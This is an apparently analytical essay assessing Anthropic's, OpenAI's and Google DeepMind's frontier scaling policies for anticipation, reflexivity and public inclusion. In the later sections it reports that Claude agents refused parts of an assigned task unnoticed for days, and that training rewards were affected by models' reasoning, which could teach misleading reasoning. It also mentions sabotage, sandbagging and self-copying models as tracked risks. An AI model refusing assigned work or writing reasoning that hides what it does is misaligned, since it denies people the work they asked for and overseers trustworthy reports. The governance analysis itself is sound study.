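This comparison with a world that nobody can observe caused another problem. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to a 3-fold scale-up a year, perhaps because chips ran short, but AI tools kept it at the usual 9-fold. A 9-fold scale-up equals two successive 3-fold ones, so progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The April test for doubling would then be satisfied, although progress had not visibly sped up.

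Anthropic ruled out this possibility in July. Progress now has to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate the company has seen without significant AI contributions over an extended period of at least three model generations. In the example, if that earlier record was 9-fold a year, progress would now have to reach 81-fold. Further acceleration also has to seem likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

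The July version is harder to reach through the second route, and someone suspicious of Anthropic might think the company is moving the threshold away as models approach it. But Anthropic published its reasons, and they fit the danger it has in mind, since steady progress is not a runaway process even if AI does much of the work. Still, under the narrower definition, a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the acceleration test, as long as the overall pace stayed normal. The full-replacement test might not catch this either, because a model would stay below it if even a few humans were still indispensable. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work at companies that rely on them heavily, which covers part of this gap.

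The second route may also give little warning. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, but if it waits to observe one, the acceleration will already have begun. OpenAI recognises this problem in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also has an earlier warning level, reached when a model is as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

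Anthropic's March 2025 policy also included an earlier threshold, for fully automating entry-level AI research, but the company removed it in the 2026 rewrite. It now says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

### What the thresholds leave out

| Risk | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One critical level, one tracked level |
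| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Included in the levels above |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Models that undermine human control | One threshold | Under research | One tracked level |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | One exploratory critical level |
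| Job losses, unequal benefits, slow social harm | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The companies disagree about several rows, so the boundaries are not a simple matter of science. They agree about the last one.

OpenAI is the most open about how it chooses which capabilities to track. The resulting risk must meet five criteria. It must be plausible, with an identifiable path to harm, and measurable, so that tests can follow it closely. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

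Job losses could be enormous and still not meet all these criteria. Large-scale job loss is plausible, lost wages could exceed the financial threshold for severity, and losses caused by newly capable AI might well count as net new. Measurement would be difficult, because testing what a model can do in an office does not show how many employers will use it to replace people. Job loss would probably fail the fifth criterion, because jobs would disappear over years and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or taxes, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

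OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes many of the slow harms that Collingridge warned about. Its purpose is sensible, since a company has less reason to hold back a model if society can repair a harm as it emerges. But a remedy that is possible in principle may never be carried out.

Persuasion is the clearest case of an excluded risk, because OpenAI used to track it. The company stopped in April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, assigns persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

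A year later it returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance document. The category includes influence operations and election interference. It is the only one of the four without tiers describing increasingly dangerous models, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the success of a propaganda campaign depends on its audience and distribution as well as the quality of its text. But monitoring detects campaigns that have already started, so it is more a reaction to manipulation than a way of anticipating it.

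Google DeepMind has at least attempted to set a threshold, with an exploratory level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. It warns that research on the subject is at an early stage and the definition may change a lot. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself.

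Google DeepMind has otherwise extended its framework to less severe versions of harms it already covered. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The tracked levels added in April 2026 set lower thresholds for risks from weapons of mass destruction and from models that might escape human control, but did not add a new kind of harm.

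The distribution of benefits gets even less attention. Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing it. The company must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it does not have to identify who receives the benefits and who bears the risks. A model could pass this test by making the world richer overall while leaving many people worse off. Members of the British public had asked how the gains and losses from new technologies would be shared.

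### Whether other documents fill the gap

The companies reply that the narrow scope is deliberate. Anthropic wants to keep its policy "focused on our most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and says its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind points to Google's AI Principles and its wider safety practices.

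A narrow focus on catastrophic risks makes sense when writing a scaling policy, just as a fire code can reasonably leave out rents. Thresholds work because they are specific, and a company that tried to set one for every social effect of AI would probably end up with vague commitments. Catastrophes also deserve special treatment, because people can often correct a mistaken forecast about office jobs but might not recover from a pandemic.

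The argument depends on the other documents covering what the scaling policies leave out, and they cover some of it. OpenAI studies the emotional effects of its products and works on standards for showing where AI-generated content came from. In June 2026 it published a public policy agenda with sections on workforce and economic transition, education, youth safety, deepfakes, and energy (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework alone therefore does not show all the subjects the company has noticed.

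None of this is tied to decisions about models in the same way. OpenAI's agenda states policy priorities, and the Preparedness Framework does not make any release depend on what happens to workers. Anthropic's usage policy can forbid harmful uses, but job losses would come mainly from uses that the company permits and sells. Its research on societal impacts is more relevant, and the Risk Reports can include any other considerations material to the risk analysis. But the scaling policy does not require the company to include that research or respond to it.

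The SPICE panel required an account of the technology's future uses and effects before it would approve even a physically harmless test, though it did not ask the scientists to predict whether anyone would ever cool the planet with particles. A frontier developer may do similar work, perhaps better and with far more money, but these policies do not require it before a model is released.

### Anticipating and predicting

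The scaling policies' conditional promises work equally well whether progress is fast or slow. In this important respect, the policies anticipate rather than predict, as Stilgoe and colleagues recommend. OpenAI and Anthropic also rightly acknowledge what is unknown. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, and Anthropic admits that it cannot specify future tests in detail.

The thresholds also depend on predictions. The buffer between a warning and a dangerous level rests on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and Google DeepMind accepts that it may have to test more often if its buffer proves too small. The company also recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals one. That may be correct, but anticipation would also involve considering whether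 moderate security would be enough if attackers got the model first and hospitals or water companies took years to adapt.

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable also narrows the range of futures its policy prepares for. OpenAI describes its tracked categories as areas where it already has mature evaluations. Less mature risks can go on a list for further research, which currently includes models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that can copy themselves and acquire resources. The list is useful for looking further ahead, and OpenAI intends to move risks from it to the tracked categories as its understanding improves. But the list includes no slow social harms. Every item on it is either another route to sudden or irreversible catastrophe or a way for a model to defeat the protections against one.

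Other developers' policies are unlikely to change this picture much. METR found that nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025 covered how often the company would evaluate its models, which suggests that regular testing has become normal. The most common threat models in that comparison were those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind emphasise.

All three policies therefore partly meet the standard for anticipation. The companies do much more than wait for harm to appear, and on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research they look ahead more rigorously than most institutions that use the language of responsible innovation probably ever will. Google DeepMind covers the widest range of harms, OpenAI gives the clearest reasons for what it excludes, and Anthropic has done the most public work on a single difficult definition. None fully meets the standard, which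 also requires a company to examine unintended social effects and who bears them, and to change its work in response to what it learns. Anthropic could start without adding a threshold by requiring its Risk Reports, which already have to weigh benefits against risks, to specify who receives the benefits and who bears the risks.

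## Reflexivity: whether the policies question their own assumptions

When Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, it was checking whether the rule matched the danger the company had in mind. It could do that well without asking whether it should build such models at all. In responsible innovation, these are two different kinds of self-criticism.

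First-order reflexivity means checking one's work against standards one already accepts, as a company does when it asks whether its staff followed the safety policy. The ethics committees in SPICE did this when they confirmed that the balloon was safe and legal. Second-order reflexivity means examining the standards themselves, the values behind them and the way the institution has framed the problem. The SPICE interviewee who said that the purpose was the problem was engaging in this kind of reflexivity.

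Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten ask for second-order public scrutiny, which examines underlying assumptions. The scrutiny should be public because colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, and outsiders can object only to reasoning they can read.

### Checks against the company's own standards

Anthropic has many first-order checks. It keeps a change log that covers every version of its policy since September 2023, usually with reasons for the changes. In each Risk Report, the company must look back as well as forward and state where its safety practices departed from what it had described, whether its decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable, and which Roadmap goals it missed. Colleagues check each draft report for weak methods and gaps before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the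 policy, approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate complaints, protect the people who make them and brief the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

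About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic published every report on time and consulted the right people, without considering whether the reports were correct.

Anthropic was doing some of this before the rewrite. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes an internal team that took an adversarial approach to the company's safety work. The team raised the possibility that testers had not drawn out everything Claude 3 Opus could do, and the company passed the team's comments to the board.

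In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would show an intolerable risk, because clear commitments help stop it from relaxing its standards under production pressure. This comes close to second-order reflexivity, since Anthropic was treating its commercial position as a possible source of error. Five months later, it dropped the requirement for prespecified tests. In the change log, it gave scientific and practical reasons for the decision but did not discuss commercial pressure.

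### What Anthropic said had gone wrong

The February 2026 rewrite is a better test of reflexivity because Anthropic was reconsidering its whole approach. In its announcement, it stated what it had hoped the original policy would achieve and judged how far each hope had come true.

| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | What it concluded in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster | It did. The company developed better classifiers to block weapons-related content and put its stricter safeguards into force in May 2025 |
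| Other companies would adopt similar policies | They did, and California, New York and the EU began to require published safety frameworks |
| Reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act | It mostly did not, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed one |
| Governments would help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone | They have moved slowly and have put competitiveness and economic growth first |

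Anthropic calls the problem in the third row a "zone of ambiguity" and uses biology as its example. Its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because the evidence was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

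The fourth row made the higher levels of the old policy look unattainable. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a level of security that could protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND considers this level currently impossible and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

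Anthropic instead changed its promise and defended the change with an argument about collective action. It reasons that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and to influence what happens. A company's promise to keep its own risk low whatever others do could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

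Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, some of which are strikingly self-critical. It thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that even insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

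### The pause commitment and two assessments of its removal

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version according to GovAI, published a personal account of it on the day of its release. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and he writes that it was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, and he does not believe that any frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy.

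Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people a different impression. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic committed itself to pausing training or deployment if it could not apply the required safeguards in time, but did not mention the exception in a footnote to the policy. According to GovAI's history of the footnote, in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended it to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The February announcement does not mention the pause commitment, although Karnofsky considers its removal the biggest change in the rewrite.

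Karnofsky's account reveals more than the company's about how the old policy affected people's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a very costly slowdown or a pause. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He also worries that the effort to prevent the theft of model weights may have drawn attention from duller improvements to the company's general security. He expects staff to write more honestly about risk when a bad finding no longer triggers consequences they consider unreasonable.

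Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI assessment, point out that in exchange Anthropic lost a credible way to signal that it believed the danger was serious, which a pause would have provided. They doubt that a published report would cause the same alarm, even if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptably high and then defend going ahead. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

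Williams and Freund began with a negative view of Anthropic's policy and became more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave a promise in place that it will not follow. This is a reasonable conclusion about the policy, but it does not excuse how Anthropic handled the earlier promise. Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. They suggest that the company may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it changed its view of which dangers matter most without giving readers its reasons.

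### Whether Anthropic examined its purpose

The collective-action argument addresses what a company already at the frontier should do if its rivals are careless, but it does not establish that the company should be there. To justify being there, Anthropic would also have to show that it is more careful than the companies that would take its place, that its safety work requires it to build frontier models, and that its presence does not make its rivals go faster. The last is the hardest to show, because any developer can justify continuing by pointing to its competitors, and Anthropic's competitors can point to each new Claude model.

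Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, argues that work on responsible innovation rarely examines how technology companies and their leaders invoke a "technological race" or "strategic competition" to justify their progress. These stories help to create the conditions they describe. Reis proposes an interactive story and a workshop to encourage technology workers to question these ideas. The proposal is untested, so it offers no evidence that such reflection would change what a company builds. But the criticism applies to Anthropic's policy, which presents competition as a problem the company faces and does not discuss how much the company adds to it.

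Karnofsky does discuss stopping. He rejects the idea that the leading developers would all hold back if they could trust each other, because he thinks some companies close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If Anthropic stopped today to raise the alarm, he expects that it would look deluded and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice in future, so at least one person at Anthropic has considered the alternative. However, he described the circumstances that would call for a pause only in a private document, which he says he may adapt for publication. Readers would need that document to judge whether Anthropic has seriously examined its purpose.

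Williams and Freund of GovAI draw a different lesson from Anthropic's reasoning. They argue that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should press harder for strong regulation than it seemed to be doing in early 2026. That June, Anthropic (2026) published proposals that would require developers to test their models for four categories of risk and publish the results, along with a risk report at least every six months. It wrote that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI, and that American states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law. These proposals answer part of the criticism. They would give outsiders more information about how companies build advanced AI, but they do not address whether those companies should build it.

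### How Anthropic weighs benefits against risks

Anthropic regularly has occasion to question its purpose only when it weighs benefits against risks in each Risk Report. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose.

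The policy prescribes no method for this weighing. Anthropic does not have to define what counts as a benefit, compare its plans with other ways of achieving the same good, or appoint anyone to argue the opposite case. When the decision rests partly on marginal risk and the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must add an analysis of the benefits of continuing, including "considerations related to our mission". The mission can therefore count as a reason to continue, but the procedure does not require anyone to ask whether the mission is good.

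Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under these rules. The company rated the danger from its models as very low for automated research, very low but not negligible for sabotage by AI models and for known types of chemical and biological weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons. To prioritize threats, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding the results. For example, it reasons that if sabotage by AI models raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe.

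On the other side, Anthropic says that being a frontier company lets it direct AI towards especially useful work, show that safety practices are practical enough for others to adopt, and inform governments and the public. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits, scientific literature search tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for making models safer, and data on how AI may affect the job market.

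The formal determination is then two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic believes that the risks are low, although the possible acceleration of AI progress makes this hard to analyse. In the second, it believes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because the work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The second sentence starts with "while we believe" but has no main clause, so an intended qualification may have been lost in editing.

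The test is narrower than the word "societal" suggests, because the only harms it counts are the company's four priority catastrophes. It counts Anthropic's research on job losses as a benefit, because the research informs the world, but leaves out the job losses that Anthropic's own products might cause. The comparison may also be lopsided. Anthropic estimates both the total risk and the part that its own models add, but it doesn't separate out the benefits that would not exist without it. A discount for charities, for example, is worth less to society if the charities could have used a competitor's model.

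Anthropic comes closest to questioning its premise just before the determination, where it writes that its position as a frontier company is not "something to be preserved at all costs" and that it could do good in many other ways. But it doesn't describe those other ways or say what would justify giving up its position. It argues only that leaving the frontier would lose an opportunity that was hard to win and would be hard to replicate.

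The brevity was more defensible in February, when Anthropic rated every priority risk as low or very low. It acknowledged that it might have to rely more on the argument about benefits if the risks rose. By August, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that seemed stronger than its best existing one, but was not slowing development broadly. A news story carried by Webull reported that Anthropic judged that its models still passed the societal cost-benefit test. Since the company chooses what to count and would lose a great deal if its models failed, a pass is only weak evidence that society benefits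 on balance.

### Self-justification and candour

The August report gave critics a more specific reason for suspicion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic had replaced its threshold for novel weapons since the previous report, and significant help was no longer enough to cross it. In August the company reported that its models may give such help but do not meet the new threshold. They would not necessarily have crossed the old one either, because it covered only far more destructive weapons. Still, the company changed the threshold and then decided that its own models did not meet it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

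METR's (2026) outside review, which drew on some unpublished material from Anthropic, found real problems with the February report's section on automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. Anthropic deserves credit for arranging the review before its policy required one. It invited scrutiny of how it knows it is right, which is the method question in the test for reflexivity. The section was about risk, so the review did not address the case for being a frontier company.

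Defenders point to how much Anthropic now discloses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. He found some of the new information alarming, but Anthropic did not have to publish it. His view of the company improved moderately, assuming it was not leaving out the worst.

Some of the disclosures were unflattering. According to the story on Webull, Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The company had also mistakenly let models' written reasoning affect their training rewards, in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for two models. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. A company that only wanted to justify itself would probably have kept quiet about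 both.

The August report therefore partly supports both sides of the earlier disagreement. Anthropic reported uncomfortable facts, as Karnofsky had hoped it would once bad findings no longer triggered a pause. It also reported a higher risk without slowing down broadly, and there was no sign of the alarm that Williams and Freund thought a pause might have caused.

Anthropic partly meets the standard for reflexivity and comes closer than the other two companies. It has publicly described which parts of its approach failed, and the person who led the rewrite has explained how the old rules put pressure on the company's judgement. It has published a short defence of its purpose but very little examination of it. It could go much further by publishing the conditions under which it would give up its place at the frontier, and by asking someone with no stake in the company to write the case against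 staying there.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also partly meet the standard, but less fully. Both question their methods in public. OpenAI has clearly explained why it tracks the risks it does and why it dropped persuasion, and Google DeepMind describes its threshold for manipulation as exploratory. But in March 2026 GovAI found that Anthropic was the only frontier company to explain in a structured way why it had decided to proceed. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's scaling policy requires the company to ask whether it should be building these models.

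## Inclusion: who takes part in writing and applying the policies

People who doubt that a company should be building frontier models are less likely to work there, so a company that wants to hear those doubts has to give outsiders a way to raise them. None of the three scaling policies guarantees members of the public a role in writing or applying it. Outside specialists do take part, and Anthropic has the most detailed rules about when and how.

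### How a decision moves through Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's development and release plans. Before they decide, Anthropic will "usually" ask for comments from its staff and from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. The requirement therefore depends on the kind of argument the executives use rather than the size of the risk. If they judged a risk to be high but justified it entirely by the benefits, the rule would not require anyone else's approval. The Trust would have no say in the decision but would probably know about it, because Anthropic has to brief it regularly on training, test results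 and safeguards.

The same two executives propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to consult anyone outside the company first. It reworded its threshold for automated research in July after problems came up in discussion, but its change log does not record whether anyone outside the company took part.

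### When Anthropic must use an outside reviewer

Anthropic has to commission an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, and readers therefore could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. If none of them does, employees who have seen the full text can raise concerns.

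Crossing Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons does not trigger a compulsory review, even if the company redacts most of the relevant chapter. Readers of such a chapter would have the most reason to want an independent check, because they could see so little of it.

The Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one, although the review may be private. The Trust did not use this power for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. The August report did contain a review generated by Claude, which raised one of the concerns in his commentary. That review may have been useful, but Claude is Anthropic's own product, so it does not count as an outside reviewer.

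Anthropic has strict rules about reviewers' independence. Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults the board about its choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

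Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only when it must do so to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the information is sensitive. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. In the ordinary process, the executives have already made their decision by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

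The reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, which key claims they dispute and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions. They may not disclose confidential information but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A bold reviewer could therefore dispute the claim that the benefits justify the risks. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their knowledge of testing, which gives them no special authority on weighing benefits against risks.

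### What the reviews have involved so far

METR has carried out several voluntary reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first concerned a 2025 pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and some of the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below a key threshold (METR, 2025). Anthropic sent out its main draft in August and revised it further in response to the reviews before publishing it (Anthropic, 2025). It also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate, since some of them hid commercially sensitive material unrelated to weapons.

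In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. METR published two versions of the review, one for Anthropic's original February report and one for a revised text that METR received on 3 March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions during the process.

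METR's review of the February Risk Report is the most revealing because METR traced a reassuring sentence back to its evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

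METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), however, reports that the survey's most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent would therefore have given the same answer. Five people first chose a different answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The survey could therefore show at most that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent.

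METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. Employees read in its title and opening line that Anthropic would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for a chance below 1 per cent.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An outsider had found a miscount that Anthropic's internal checks had missed, and Anthropic was expected to correct it. That is a real contribution, though METR might have had to disagree with the conclusion if it had had only the published evidence.

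The arrangement had weaknesses. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions and no veto. The freedom to publish in Anthropic's current policy is closer to that. Timing was also a problem. METR started on 6 March, after Anthropic had published the report, and delivered its final versions 52 days later, on 27 April, while the policy's timetable would have given it 30 days.

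For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies took part in this pilot voluntarily. Without such work, the public depends heavily on what the companies choose to report, a criticism GovAI also makes of Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap.

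### The other two companies and the SPICE panel

OpenAI's top management appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group recommends what to do about each model, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides. They can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

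OpenAI largely decides when outsiders take part. If it thinks a release needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for opinions, which become part of the evidence. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company "may" seek input from experts "and other stakeholders". In practice, OpenAI does more than this wording requires. Its account of external testing describes asking outside assessors to review its methods as well as its models, for example for the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models. When it announced its response to Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI also promised to work with governments, safety institutes and civil society on deployment.

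Google DeepMind's governance section is a single paragraph. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to escalation procedures, but does not name the people or committees that make the decisions, so an outsider who wanted to object to a decision would not know whom to contact. The company involves external parties "where required or appropriate". The newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement, and both criticisms seem fair.

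| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts, other staff, usually some trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Not named |
| Role of the board | Informed; must approve if marginal risk is central | Oversees; can reverse decisions | Not specified |
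| When outsiders must take part | Highly capable model and heavily redacted report, or at the Trust's request | No fixed requirement | No fixed requirement beyond what the law demands |

The five-member panel that judged the SPICE balloon test included two sociologists and an environmental campaigner. None of the three companies reserves a place for people with such backgrounds. If the funders of SPICE had chosen the panel by Anthropic's standard of technical expertise, they would probably have kept only the atmospheric scientist and the aerospace engineer. Those two could have judged whether the balloon was safe, but safety was not the main point in dispute.

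Of the three criteria for public dialogue, METR's work for Anthropic does best on quality. The reviewers spent weeks on the evidence, asked detailed questions, published their disagreements and came back for later reports. The work does less well on intensity. Anthropic now selects reviewers carefully, but they usually arrive after the company has chosen its threat models, trained the model and made its decision. The 2025 pilot was better because METR commented before publication. The work does badly on openness because METR is a specialist organisation that introduced the idea of scaling policies. METR can tell Anthropic that a survey is unsound, but it doesn't represent the people who would bear the risk.

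### Public input on how models behave

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted ordinary people, though about different matters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. The "constitution" is a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the population, used an online platform to propose principles and vote on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

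The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. In 2024, the experiment led Anthropic to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

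OpenAI began by funding outside teams to develop ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. In May 2023 its *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme offered ten grants of $100,000 each, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it reported on the projects and announced a team to build on them.

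This led to a more direct exercise in August 2025, *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec*. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contentious requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the document's recommendations. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others.

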